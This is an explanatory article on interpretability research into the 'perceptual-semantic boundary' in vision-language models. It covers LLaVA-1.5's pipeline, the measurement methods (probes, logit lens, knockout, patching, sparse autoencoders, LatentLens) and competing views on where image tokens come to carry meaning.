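# The perceptual-semantic boundary in vision-language transformers

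## What a boundary between perception and meaning would be in a transformer

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. Most VLMs join two transformers, the type of layered network used in today's chatbots. A vision encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors (long rows of numbers), and a language model processes those vectors together with the user's question to write an answer. Early in this process, the vectors describe appearance, such as edges, colours, textures and positions. By the end, they must enable the model to produce words such as "dog" or "asleep", which name kinds and states of things. The perceptual-semantic boundary is the layer, or range of layers, where information about meaning takes over from information about appearance.

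Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside such networks, disagree about where that boundary lies and whether there is only one. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because researchers can define "boundary" in at least four ways, which can give different answers. Following one picture through one model helps show why.

### One picture and one question in LLaVA-1.5

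*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, a simply designed open VLM that many later experiments use. Suppose a user gives it a photograph of a brown dog asleep on a red sofa and asks, "What animal is on the sofa?"

The software first resizes the photograph to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into square patches 14 pixels wide. This produces a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches, a count that *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) also gives for this model. The patches go into the vision encoder, CLIP, which was trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, the encoder has 24 layers and the language model has 32, according to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026). Inside the encoder, every patch can exchange information with every other patch, so the output vector for a patch of brown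 fur already reflects the sofa and the rest of the dog.

The connector, a small trained network of two layers, then maps the encoder's vectors into the language model's vector space. *X-LLaVA* (2024) reports that it takes in 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers and outputs 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers (5,120 is the width of the 13-billion-parameter version). The connector processes each vector separately and drops none. Its output vectors are the image tokens, each of which stands for one patch.

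The language model, Vicuna, receives a single sequence. *LLaVA-Mini* (2025) describes its order as a fixed system prompt, then the 576 image tokens, then the user's question. After the sequence passes through all the layers, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for every word or word-piece in the vocabulary. This produces a score for each, and "dog" should have the highest. The model appends that word to the sequence and repeats the process for the next one.

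Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, note that the language model holds more than 95% of the parameters in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, so most of the processing that could turn appearance into meaning happens there. They also stress that LLaVA is never trained to predict the next token at image positions. Liu and colleagues train the connector on 558,000 image-text pairs, then train the connector and language model together on 665,000 instruction-and-answer examples, and in both stages the loss is computed only on the text. Training therefore requires the vector at an image position only to be useful to later positions, not to resemble a word.

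### The residual stream, the causal mask and the numbering of layers

A transformer layer does not replace the vector at a position. It computes an update and adds it on. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. For position i and layer l the rule is

h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

where h is the vector, a is the output of the attention step, which brings in information from other positions, and f is the output of the feed-forward step, which works on one position alone. As Elhage and colleagues note, what a layer writes into the stream stays there unless a later layer actively deletes it. This already makes trouble for a tidy boundary. If some layer adds "dog" to the stream, "brown" and "curly" need not leave, and one vector can carry both for the rest of the way.

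Attention has a restriction in language models that it lacks in the vision encoder. Each position computes a match score s(i, j) with every other position j, and the model turns the scores into weights:

weight(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / Σ exp s(i, k), summing over all positions k

The causal mask sets s(i, j) to minus infinity whenever j comes after i. Since exp(−∞) is zero, no position receives information from later ones. This is natural for text, because a model that predicts the next word must not have access to it. It is odd for a picture, because the bottom-right patch can use information from all the others while the top-left patch can use none. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) treats this imbalance as a defect and removes the mask among image tokens.

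The mask has a second effect, which matters more for the boundary. In LLaVA-1.5 the question follows the image, so image tokens cannot draw on the question. The vectors at all 576 image positions are identical at every layer whether the question is "What animal is on the sofa?" or "What colour is the sofa?" Any processing specific to the question must happen at the question's own positions or at the last position. A boundary measured at the image tokens therefore depends on the image and the system prompt, but not on the question, which can affect a boundary measured at the last position.

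In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of putting the question before the image. They measured the cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, between the image vectors in Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model, and the vectors the same image produces alone. With the question last, the average was 0.91, and they attribute the gap from 1 to the system prompt. With the question first, it fell to 0.86, and to 0.62 in the most affected patches. A prior question therefore changes the image tokens, and in their examples the words nearest to those tokens shift towards the words of the question. But accuracy fell in four of the five models tested, and LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to everything.

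Layer 0 usually refers to the vectors that enter the language model, and the output of each following block gets the next number. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026) uses this convention. The count excludes the encoder's own layers, so "before the language model" means at layer 0 or earlier. Neo and colleagues report positions "out of 33 layers" for a model with 32 blocks, which makes sense if they count the input as a layer. Such off-by-one differences are harmless, but comparisons across models need relative depth, which is the layer number divided by the number of layers. For example, layer 16 of 32 has a relative depth of 0.5.

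In some newer models, visual information enters the language model at several layers, not only at layer 0. *CueClash* (2026) explains that Qwen3-VL adds features from three intermediate layers of the vision encoder to the first three layers of the language model.

### Appearance and meaning in the same photograph

Perceptual information in a vector describes how something looks, including its colour, texture, edges, shape and position. Semantic information describes what the thing is and how it relates to other things, which is roughly what a caption would contain. The photograph of the dog has examples of both.

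| Part of the picture | Perceptual information | Semantic information |
|---|---|---|
| A patch on the dog's back | brown, curly, fine-grained | part of a dog |
| The sofa | a large red area with a straight top edge | a sofa, a piece of furniture |
| Dog and sofa together | brown area overlaps the upper half of the red area | the dog is lying on the sofa |
| The whole scene | warm colours, brighter near the top | a pet asleep in a living room |

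Either side of a pair can change without the other. If the dog were black, the right-hand column would stay the same. If a brown, curly cushion with the same outline replaced the dog, much of the left-hand column would still apply, but "dog" and "asleep" would not.

Some properties are hard to classify as perceptual or semantic. Position in the frame is perceptual, yet "left of the lamp" is a relation. Counting dots requires some notion of what a dot is. Researchers draw the line where their experimental tasks allow. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026) uses membership in a class, such as "dog" or "cat", as its semantic property. This is the clearest case, so the tests below also use category.

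Perceptual information reaches the language model. *CueClash* reports that in the two Qwen3-VL models it examines, a fitted readout recovers scene depth as early as layer 0, with an R² of 0.86 (1 would be perfect prediction). It remains an open question at which layer category information appears, and at which layer it starts to affect the answer.

### Four tests that could each define the boundary

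A boundary in the strict sense would be the depth at which a falling curve for appearance crosses a rising curve for meaning. Researchers rarely have both curves, so they track one of four common measurements of meaning across the layers and look for the depth at which it passes some threshold.

**Can a probe recover the category?** A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on the vectors of one layer while leaving the VLM itself untouched. Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, average the image-token vectors of each picture at layer l and rescale the result to get a vector z. They then choose a matrix W that minimises

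‖ZW − Y‖² + λ‖W‖²

where the rows of Z are the vectors z for the training pictures, Y holds the correct labels and λ keeps the weights small. For a new picture the prediction is the label with the highest score in zW. With object categories as labels, the boundary is the first layer where accuracy on unseen pictures passes a threshold fixed beforehand.

A successful probe shows that information is present in an accessible form, but not that the model uses it. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies small nonlinear probes at the last position of the prompt, using pictures whose true count contradicts the familiar one. Among the examples where Qwen models gave the familiar, wrong number, a probe at at least one intermediate layer assigned more than half its probability to the true number in 49.8% of cases for a 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for a 7-billion-parameter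 one. Training a probe at every layer and reporting only the best one can also overstate the result, because the best score is partly luck. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* guards against this by choosing the layer on one part of the data and scoring it on another.

**Do the image tokens resemble words?** The logit lens takes the unembedding matrix, which the model applies only after its last layer, and applies it to a vector from a middle layer:

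word scores = h(i, l) × U

If "dog" gets the highest score at a patch of the dog, the vector at that depth already points towards the word. The method requires no training. Neo and colleagues applied it to LLaVA-1.5 and counted, at each layer, the object patches whose top word names the object. The count peaked on average at layer 25.7 of their 33.

Where the boundary appears to lie depends a lot on how it is measured. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) show in *LatentLens* that the logit lens and a related method, which compares vectors with the model's input embeddings, both score a vector against a fixed set of reference vectors and return the labels of the closest. They liken both to untrained linear probes. Their own method, LatentLens, instead uses the vectors of words inside whole sentences as references. The logit lens tends to work best near the output, where vectors are about to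 become words, so if it returns nonsense at layer 5, either no meaning is present or meaning is present in a direction that the unembedding matrix does not pick out.

A representation that resembles a word does not necessarily carry category information, because the word may describe appearance. On a patterned sweater, Neo and colleagues found "diam" (the start of "diamond") and "cross", which describe the pattern.

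Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on the image by disrupting part of the model and checking how the output changes. The crudest method, token ablation, replaces chosen image tokens with an average vector. Neo and colleagues did this at the input to an object's patches and their immediate neighbours, about 33 tokens. The object disappeared from 72% of the descriptions that had named it, compared with 2% when they ablated 40 random tokens.

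Attention knockout is finer. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, devised it for text-only models. To stop position r from drawing on position c at a given layer, they set the corresponding entry of the attention mask to minus infinity for every attention head, which is the same trick as the causal mask:

M(r, c) = −∞

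They do this over a window of neighbouring layers, nine of 48 in one model and five of 28 in another, and slide the window along. Information was crossing in the window where the probability of the right answer falls most. Neo and colleagues used windows of about ten layers on LLaVA-1.5, which are too wide to locate anything at a single layer.

Layer skipping tests the processing of the image as well as the transfer of image information to the text. Palacios and colleagues copy the image vectors from layer l directly to a later layer l′, bypassing the layers in between, and prevent the text from attending to the image in those layers. If the answer doesn't change, the model did not need those layers for the image.

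With all these methods, the result depends on which links the researcher cuts, so two knockout studies can lead to different conclusions about whether and where the image matters. Abhinandan and colleagues blocked only the direct link from the last position to the image, at every layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, with the question in its usual place after the image. Accuracy did not change. Blocking the link from the last position to the question reduced accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. Image information had probably already reached the question's positions and travelled on from there, so the direct link was not needed. However, the intact model scored only 58.8% on these yes/no items, so there was not much accuracy to lose. Palacios and colleagues cut the links from the image to all text positions and found large losses in the middle of the network.

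**Does an edit change the answer in the expected way?** Removal shows that something was necessary. Editing can show what it was. In activation patching the researcher runs the model on two matched pictures, say the dog on the sofa and a cat on the same sofa, and at one layer replaces the first run's image vectors with the second's:

H(dog run, l) ← H(cat run, l)

The rest of the computation then runs as normal. If the answer changes to "cat", the vectors at that layer still carried the information that decides between the two answers. Xu and colleagues subtract the original answer's score from the score of the donor picture's answer, and check how often the swap raises this margin. Because any foreign vector may disturb the output a little, they then subtract how often the margin rises when the donor is a different picture with the same label as the original. Their swaps worked in early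 and middle layers but less consistently at the last block they tested, although a probe could still read some labels there.

Information can also be spread across neighbouring layers, so a swap at one layer might miss it. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) repeats its patching experiments on Qwen3-VL-4B with three layers at a time and finds the same pattern as with one.

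Patching moves everything at once. The cat's colour travels along with its being a cat, unless the two pictures match in all other respects. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) allows a narrower edit. It is a separate network that a researcher trains to rewrite each vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

z = ReLU(Eh + b), h ≈ Dz + c

E and D are learned matrices, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of z, so most entries of z end up at zero. The columns of D are the features. Some may correspond to an idea such as "dog", but training doesn't guarantee this, so the researcher has to check. To make an edit, the researcher lowers the "dog" entry, raises the "cat" entry and adds the resulting difference to the residual stream. By this test, the boundary is the first layer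 where the edit reliably changes the answer to "cat" without changing unrelated answers, such as the colour of the sofa.

### How one model can give four answers

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a researcher runs all four tests on a VLM whose language model has 32 layers, using pictures of animals on sofas.

| Test (invented results) | Criterion | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
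| Linear probe on image tokens | first layer with 90% accuracy on category | 4 | 0.13 |
| Feature edit, "dog" to "cat" | first layer where the answer follows in 90% of pictures | 10 | 0.31 |
| Attention knockout, text to image | centre of the five-layer window with the largest loss | 15 | 0.47 |
| Logit lens on image tokens | layer where most object patches give the right word | 25 | 0.78 |

These results are consistent with each other. By layer 4, a trained classifier can read the category from the vectors. An edit at that depth fails because layers 5 to 9 recompute the category from the appearance information still in the stream and overwrite the change. From layer 10, the edit holds. The text positions receive the information they need from the image between layers 13 and 17, so blocking the links there ruins the answer, and editing the image tokens after layer 17 has no effect. The image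 tokens continue to drift towards words, and most reach them at layer 25. Someone using only the logit lens would therefore place the boundary at a depth where the image tokens no longer affect the answer to this question. The depth in the first row also changes if the probe's pass mark is raised from 90% to 98%.

Real measurements are spread across layers in a similar way. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, Palacios and colleagues found that skipping five consecutive layers did the most damage around layer 8. Vectors of the same class clustered most tightly at layer 12, where about 90% of a vector's nearest neighbours shared its class. A linear probe for the answer levelled off around layer 14, and the logit lens matched the probe's accuracy only in later layers. The spread reflects the tokens examined as well as the method, since the skipping experiment altered image tokens while the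 other three measurements used the last position of the prompt.

Evidence of this kind has led to four positions on the boundary. The first, which Krojer and colleagues support with LatentLens, is that image tokens carry meaning before the language model processes them. The second, defended by Palacios and colleagues, is that meaning forms across a stretch of middle layers, where image and text representations come to match. The third is that a single layer, layer 21, is the interface between perception and meaning and contains the circuits, the groups of components that together carry out visual reasoning. The fourth is that no single boundary exists, because different kinds of information become readable and usable at different depths while appearance persists alongside meaning.

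## The view that image tokens carry meaning before the language model processes them

On this view, the vision encoder and the connector turn appearance into meaning, so the language model receives image tokens that already represent objects. In the photograph of the dog on the sofa, the token for a patch of the dog's back would carry "part of a dog" at layer 0, alongside "brown" and "curly". This requires that information about objects emerge inside the encoder and leave the connector in a form close to the one the language model uses for word meanings.

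### Stages inside the vision encoder

CLIP learned from captions, which mostly name things, so its last layers should hold information about objects. It is harder to guess how early that information appears.

Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, gave an early description of stages in such an encoder. They trained copies of CLIP's encoder on synthetic images of small coloured shapes. In the simpler task, the model had to decide whether two shapes matched in both colour and outline. In the harder task, it had to decide whether two pairs of shapes showed the same relation (both matching or both differing). Each layer has several attention heads, units that compute their own attention weights. For each head, the researchers measured how much attention went from a shape's patches to patches outside that shape. In the first half of the network, attention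 mostly stayed inside the shape. Around layer 6, most of it began to go outside, as heads connected one shape with another. In the harder task, connections within a pair peaked before connections between pairs.

Lepori and colleagues called these the perceptual stage and the relational stage. The model's answer depended on the contents of the perceptual stage. By swapping only the part of a shape's vector that held its colour, they could change the answer from "different" to "same" while leaving the outline unchanged.

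This finding is more useful as a precedent for separate processing stages than as evidence of where the boundary lies. The relational stage doesn't need object categories, because a network can match two red squares without representing what a square is. The architecture alone doesn't guarantee the stages either. Lepori and colleagues found no clear transition in a network that they trained from scratch on the simpler task, or in DINO, an encoder that learns from images without captions, on the harder one. They did find one in DINOv2, DINO's successor.

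Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Images Like Texts*, measured LLaVA-1.5's own encoder more directly. They removed every encoder layer after a chosen one and sent the output through the connector into the language model. They applied the logit lens to the image positions at layer 25 of the language model, where it returns the most meaningful words. Repeating this for each encoder layer gave them a word for every patch at every encoder layer. In 50 photographs, they counted attribute words, such as "yellow" and "fur", and names of the main objects, such as "bear". Attribute words began to increase at encoder layer 5, peaked around layer 15 of 24 and then dropped suddenly as object names replaced them.

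That nearly meets a strict definition of the boundary, which requires the two curves to cross, and it happens inside the encoder, a little past relative depth 0.6. A second test supports this result. Li and colleagues took questions of the form "Is there a bear in the image?" and counted the answer as yes if the object's name or a synonym appeared at any patch. Accuracy stayed at about 50%, the level of guessing, until around encoder layer 12, where it started to rise.

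Li and colleagues acknowledge that the connector was trained only on the encoder's final output, whereas here it receives output from earlier layers. They argue that it should still work because the encoder's residual stream carries every earlier layer's output to the end. This is only partly convincing, because a nonlinear network that can process a sum may not be able to process one part of it alone. The readings from the shallowest layers are mostly punctuation and blank spaces, which could be because those layers carry no meaning or because the connector is unsuited to their output.

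The readings were also taken after 25 layers of the language model, which may have contributed to the results. But the language model was the same in every run, and only the point where the encoder was cut changed. The later encoder layers therefore supply something the system needs to name objects, though this experiment can't show whether they supply enough on their own.

Karki, Vázquez and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, avoided both problems by studying encoders alone. They paired photographs of, say, horses with images of the written word "horse" in many fonts, sizes and backgrounds. At each layer they trained a classifier on the photographs and tested it on the written words, then did the reverse. A classifier can only pass this test if the encoder represents the animal and its written name in a similar way. For comparison, they also trained and tested classifiers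 on photographs alone and on words alone. Since the tests have different numbers of possible answers, they converted accuracy into the share of the distance between chance and perfection:

gain = (accuracy − chance) / (100 − chance)

In a CLIP model with about a billion parameters, recognition of photographs began to rise steeply at a relative depth of 0.4, and recognition of written words at 0.6. Transfer between the two increased noticeably only after 0.9.

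One might suspect that the late transfer reflects spelling, so they compared each photograph with its correct name and with a word one letter away, such as "house" for "horse":

gap = cos(correct word, photograph) − cos(lookalike word, photograph)

In the early and middle layers both words were about equally similar to the photograph. In CLIP's deepest layers the correct word pulled ahead.

Even within one encoder, the depth of the boundary depends on how "meaning" is defined. Meaning appears around the middle of CLIP if the vectors only have to group photographs by kind, but in the last tenth if they must also connect a thing with its name. CLIP captures relations less well. When Karki and colleagues matched composed scenes of fruit with written descriptions of number, size or direction, CLIP's deepest layers did better than chance, but the scores were low, and lowest for direction. The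 encoder's output may represent "dog" and "sofa" more reliably than "the dog is to the left of the lamp".

Encoders trained without captions behave differently. Karki and colleagues tested DINO and MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches, at the same size as CLIP. Both recognised photographs and written words well by relative depth 0.6 to 0.7, but transfer between photographs and words stayed near chance at every layer. A DINO model with 7 billion parameters did show transfer in its deep layers, but it had also trained on 8 billion images instead of 2 billion, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and data. Choosing training images with more text in them helped only modestly.

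If sorting by kind doesn't require captions, separately trained vision and language models might organise the world in similar ways, which would make it easy for a connector to link them. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) tested this with DINOv2 and several text-only models. Using 1,000 captioned photographs, the study fitted a linear map from one model's vectors to the other's and measured how well it predicted held-out examples. Early vision layers predicted every language layer poorly. Later vision layers did much better, and they predicted the later language layers best.

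Turning the photographs grey or rotating them by 15 degrees did not lower the match. Removing the background lowered it, and removing the foreground objects lowered it further. This suggests that the two kinds of model share more information about content than about appearance, although blanking out half a picture also changes its appearance. A fitted map also shows only that a correspondence exists, and a VLM's connector still has to learn it in training.

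### How LatentLens compares image tokens with words in context

The older lenses often returned nonsense for image tokens entering the language model at layer 0. Krojer and colleagues attribute this to the lenses' fixed reference vectors. For example, the input embedding of "stories" is the same whether the word means tales or the floors of a building. A few layers into the language model, the vector for "stories" in "building with many stories" reflects the meaning "floors". An image token for part of a tall building might closely resemble that vector but have little in common with the input embedding.

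LatentLens searches for matches of this kind as follows.

1. The researchers run 2.99 million short descriptions through the language model as plain text. The descriptions come from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people described individual regions. At eight layers (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 24 and two near the end) they store the vectors of the words, keeping at most 20 for each entry in the model's vocabulary.

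2. They take an image token h from any layer and compute its cosine similarity with every stored vector r, including vectors from other layers:

   cos(h, r) = (h · r) / (‖h‖ ‖r‖)

3. They keep the five most similar vectors and return the descriptions they came from, with the matching word marked. For a patch of a clock tower, one result was "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

None of this involves training, but it does require judging whether the five words fit each patch. There are far too many patches for people to do this, so Krojer and colleagues used GPT-5. It receives the photograph with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours, along with the five words. The sentences the words came from are left out because including them made GPT-5's judgments inconsistent. A token counts as interpretable if GPT-5 finds that at least one of the five words names something visible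 in the box, is more loosely associated with it, or names something elsewhere in the picture.

To check the judge, the researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves. GPT-5 agreed with the human majority in 84.4% of them. Some agreement would occur by luck, so they also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Their value is 0.68, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 51% of cases. That value is respectable for a judgement as loose as whether a word fits a patch, but the judge's answers still differ from people's in about one case in six.

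### Readable tokens at the language model's input

Krojer and colleagues built nine VLMs by pairing each of three language models with each of three vision encoders. They trained only the connectors, using detailed captions. This makes the test cleaner because the language models never adapted to images. If image tokens resemble words in context, the connector must have mapped them to regions of the language model's representation space that already encoded such meanings. They also tested six ready-made VLMs, including LLaVA-1.5.

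LatentLens made an average of 68% of image tokens interpretable across all 15 models and all layers studied, compared with 32% for the embedding lens, which uses the input embeddings as its reference, and 24% for the logit lens. In the nine controlled models, the LatentLens figure was mostly between 60% and 85% at every layer, starting from the input. The logit lens figure stayed below 25% in the lower layers, then rose steeply in the later layers of most models.

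The logit lens has another weakness, which shows up in photographs of written text. At a patch showing the word "couch", LatentLens returned "couch" while the logit lens returned "potato". The unembedding matrix serves to predict the next word, and "couch potato" is a common phrase. A possible remedy is the tuned lens, which adds a small trained correction at each layer before the same final step. It hardly helped:

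| Language model and encoder | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B with SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3 8B with DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2 7B with SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% | 74.3% |
| OLMo 7B with CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% | 72.3% |

These numbers weaken one argument for a late boundary. The late peak that Neo and colleagues found with the logit lens shows when image tokens come to resemble output words. The tokens may have carried the same meaning much earlier in another form.

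The row for DINOv2 is the most surprising, because SigLIP, like CLIP, learned from captions and DINOv2 had no text at all in its training. It also fits oddly with the failure of the billion-parameter DINO to link photographs with written names. The likeliest explanation is that the encoder sorts pictures by kind and the connector, which does learn from captions, supplies the link from kinds to words. (The two experiments used different DINO models and very different tests, so this is a reconciliation and not a finding.)

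Variations in training support that division of labour. With OLMo and CLIP, replacing the three-layer connector with a single matrix changed interpretability by only 0.2 percentage points, and training on one-sentence captions lowered it by 2.5. But when Krojer and colleagues trained the connector to answer "top" or "bottom" to questions about where an object was, interpretability fell by 34.2 points, and none of the five nearest words matched those from the original model. The encoder was the same throughout, so its information about objects takes word-like form only when the connector's training rewards descriptions.

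The timing during training also fits this view, since tokens became interpretable in the earliest layers first. After 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps, 67% of tokens were interpretable at layers 0 and 1, compared with 17% in the deeper layers.

### The Mid-Layer Leap

Because LatentLens stores text vectors from several layers, it also shows which layer's vectors an image token most resembles. Layer-0 image tokens mostly resemble text vectors from the middle of the network, typically layers 8 to 16, rather than the earliest ones. With OLMo and SigLIP, most of the closest matches came from layer 8. Krojer and colleagues call this pattern the Mid-Layer Leap and found it in all six ready-made models, though in Qwen2-VL the leap was only to layer 4.

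Their explanation is that a word's initial vector contains no information about the surrounding words, and the language model needs several layers to add it. An image token's vector already includes context from the encoder, so it starts in a state that a word reaches only in later layers. As evidence, they measured how much token vectors change across layers. In the frozen models, a text vector's cosine similarity with its layer-0 version often fell below 0.4 by layer 4, while an image vector's often stayed above 0.8 through the middle layers.

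Some details complicate the leap. The pool contains no layer-0 text vectors, so image tokens could not be matched to text input embeddings. The best matches could also be weak, with cosine similarities of about 0.15 to 0.4 at layer 16 in several models. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, the closest text vectors came from layer 16 regardless of the image token's layer. If image tokens were passing through the same stages as text from a later starting point, their best matches should come from deeper layers as they move through the model. The constant match may reflect something about layer 16 itself. Krojer and colleagues checked one possible cause, a few extreme dimensions dominating the similarity, and found no systematic sign of it.

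The small movement of image tokens also has a mundane explanation. In these models, image vectors are longer than text vectors, often by a factor of ten to a hundred. If a layer's update u points at right angles to the vector h, the similarity before and after is

cos(h, h + u) = 1 / √(1 + (‖u‖/‖h‖)²)

When h is ten times as long as u, the cosine similarity is 0.995. Adding u barely changes the direction of h, even if the addition matters to some later layer. In Qwen2-VL, whose developers also trained the language model on images, the similarity of image tokens to their layer-0 versions fell from 0.96 to 0.10 across the network. Stability may therefore be a property of frozen language models more than of image tokens.

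In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim about stability. They argue that image tokens arrive "semantically dense" while text tokens do not, so the early layers process the text and later layers draw on the image. In their main model, PaliGemma-3B, whose language model has 18 layers, image tokens changed little from one layer to the next, with similarity dipping to about 0.91 between layers 14 and 15. But comparing neighbouring layers can hide a lot of movement. Seventeen steps at a similarity of 0.97 would leave a similarity of only about 0.6 between the first and last layers if each step went in a new direction.

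Their patching experiment looks more decisive. They took vectors from layers 2 to 4 and wrote them over the vectors at layers 15 to 17, once for the image positions and once for the text positions. To measure the effect, they compared the model's word probabilities before the change, p, with those after it, q:

KL = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)], summing over all words w

The measure is zero when the predictions are identical, and it averaged 0.20 for the image and 34.23 for the text. Shanbhag and colleagues take this as proof that image representations hardly change.

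However, the comparison is uneven. The text positions include the last one, where the model produces its answer, so overwriting that vector just before the output is bound to ruin the prediction. The model produces no output at the image positions. If the text positions already held the image information needed for the answer by layer 15, replacing the image tokens there would do little harm, however much they had changed. Attention from the last position to the image did peak at layer 16, which suggests that the model still draws some information from the image that late, but attention weights don't show what information is transferred. When the researchers patched early image vectors into the middle layers instead, the divergence was 0.89, more than four times as large. This hints that image tokens change in some useful way between the early and middle layers.

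The evidence for density itself is thin. The researchers picked patches by hand, such as a blueberry in a bowl of fruit and a dog's eye, and found that each patch's nearest neighbours at layer 0 were visually related patches. Blueberries look alike, so similar appearance alone would give the same result. For text, they searched the whole vocabulary for neighbours of words such as "car" and "ocean" and found mainly spelling variants. The two results are not directly comparable because one search was among patches and the other was through a vocabulary.

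*Process then Retrieve* also reports a test that replaced eight image tokens per picture with the vectors of matching caption words, after which those positions received more attention. The paper infers that the model devotes less attention to tokens that need less processing. Alternatively, a language model trained extensively on text may attend more to vectors that look like text. Most of these experiments used 100 to 200 samples, and the paper lists the lack of a controlled retraining experiment among its limitations. It offers a plausible account of why VLMs neglect images, but little independent support for the view that image tokens carry meaning at layer 0.

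### Pictures made from words

A better independent test works in the opposite direction. Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, started from a word and searched for a picture to match it inside Gemma 3 4B, a VLM with 34 language-model layers. They took the vector of a word such as "Jupiter" at a chosen layer and subtracted the average vector of 100 other words, which left what is distinctive about Jupiter. Then they began with a plain grey image and adjusted it over 600 steps to make this quantity as large as possible:

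cos(vector of the image at layer l, vector of the word at layer l)

The image's vector here is a weighted average over its patches, with more weight on patches that already resemble the word.

Such a search can find patterns that look like noise and exploit quirks of the model. To discourage this, the researchers built the image from components at many resolutions and repeatedly shifted it and added noise. They then showed the result to GPT-5, which was not used in the search, and asked what it was. If GPT-5 recognises Jupiter, the word's vector must have specified something about how Jupiter looks.

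The tests covered over 100 concepts at seven layers. At layer 1, after a single block of the language model, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, about 70% of the seasons, about half of the activities and about 30% of the celebrations. It failed on famous people and nationalities at every layer.

GPT-5 had a hint in these tests because the question named the category, as in "What animal is in the image?" Without the hint, GPT-5 did reliably well only on animals, at about 45% in layers 1 and 5. The tests also covered only ten animals, six celebrations and four seasons, and a random guess among the seasons is right a quarter of the time. Some of the pictures contained the concept's written name instead of depicting it, and the researchers did not count how many. Those pictures show that Gemma links written words in images with words in text, but they are no evidence that the look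 of a dog leads to "dog".

At layers 15 and 20, recognition fell almost to zero. The method can find a match but can't rule one out, so the drop may reflect a failure of the method rather than a loss of meaning. Wybitul and colleagues found no such drop when they ran the animal test on another model, InternVL 3 8B.

These results may be compatible with the Mid-Layer Leap. Wybitul and colleagues match images with words at layer 1, while Krojer and colleagues find that early image tokens most resemble word representations from layers 8 to 16. An image can match a word at layer 1 and still be closer to representations from later layers. The synthetic pictures are also built to match, and ordinary photographs may match much less closely. In a small check with real photographs of apples and oranges, the vector for each word was closer to the matching fruit than to the other in the early and late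 layers of Gemma. The two fruits usually differ in colour, so this result could reflect either category or appearance.

### What counts as interpretable, and in which models

The same doubt applies to the 68%. GPT-5 was instructed to count colours, textures and materials as visible content, so a token that matches "brown" is as interpretable as one that matches "dog". Among the matches that name something visible, the most frequent words were "black", "white", "gray" and "brown", partly because a few colours recur everywhere while object names are spread over thousands of words. Colour words made up only 5% to 6% of all matches in the early layers and about 3% in the late ones. Words for shape and texture made up under 1%, and nouns 45% to 50%. Most of the matches LatentLens finds are therefore not colours, but the 68% still does not isolate semantic information in the sense that matters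 for the boundary.

A more serious problem is that a model can score nearly 40% on this measure with tokens that reveal almost nothing about the objects in the image. The connector that learned only to answer "top" or "bottom" still left about 38% of tokens interpretable (72.3% minus 34.2 points). The interpretations were a handful of generic words, such as "upper", "background" and "outside", that fit many patches in many pictures.

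Results vary widely among the ready-made models. Molmo-7B-D averaged 86% and Molmo-72B 78%, while Qwen2-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.5-7B scored between 55% and 62%. Two of the larger models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, reached only 33% to 35%. That is higher than the older lenses scored on the same models, but no better than the floor set by the "top" or "bottom" connector. Size alone can't explain these low scores, since Molmo-72B is larger than either model. Krojer and colleagues leave the question open. Perhaps the image tokens in these two models carry less meaning in word-like form, or carry it in a form that a pool of short captions does not capture.

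The pool could also inflate the results. Every description in it comes from someone describing part of a photograph, so even a poor match returns a word about visible scenes, and some of these words will fit by chance. The abundance of nouns may also come from the captions, as the researchers acknowledge. When they varied the size of the pool on three of the controlled models, 1% of it gave 67% interpretable tokens and all of it gave 72%. They did not test a different kind of text, such as news reports or legal documents. If image tokens still matched fitting words there, it would be much harder to attribute the matches to the captions.

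The largest gap in this evidence is that Krojer and colleagues say they have not studied whether these readings affect what a VLM does. In their data, models with DINOv2 had tokens about as interpretable as the others, yet GPT-4o rated their captions at 4.4 out of 10 on average, against 6.8 for models with CLIP or SigLIP. The LatentLens readings did not reflect whatever made the captions worse. Making the "dog"-to-"cat" edit at layer 0 would be a direct test. Until someone does this on a range of models, the readings establish only that information about objects is available at the input, in many VLMs and in a form close to language. The language model may still need to process that information, and LLaVA-1.5 does lose accuracy when its image tokens bypass some of the language model's layers.

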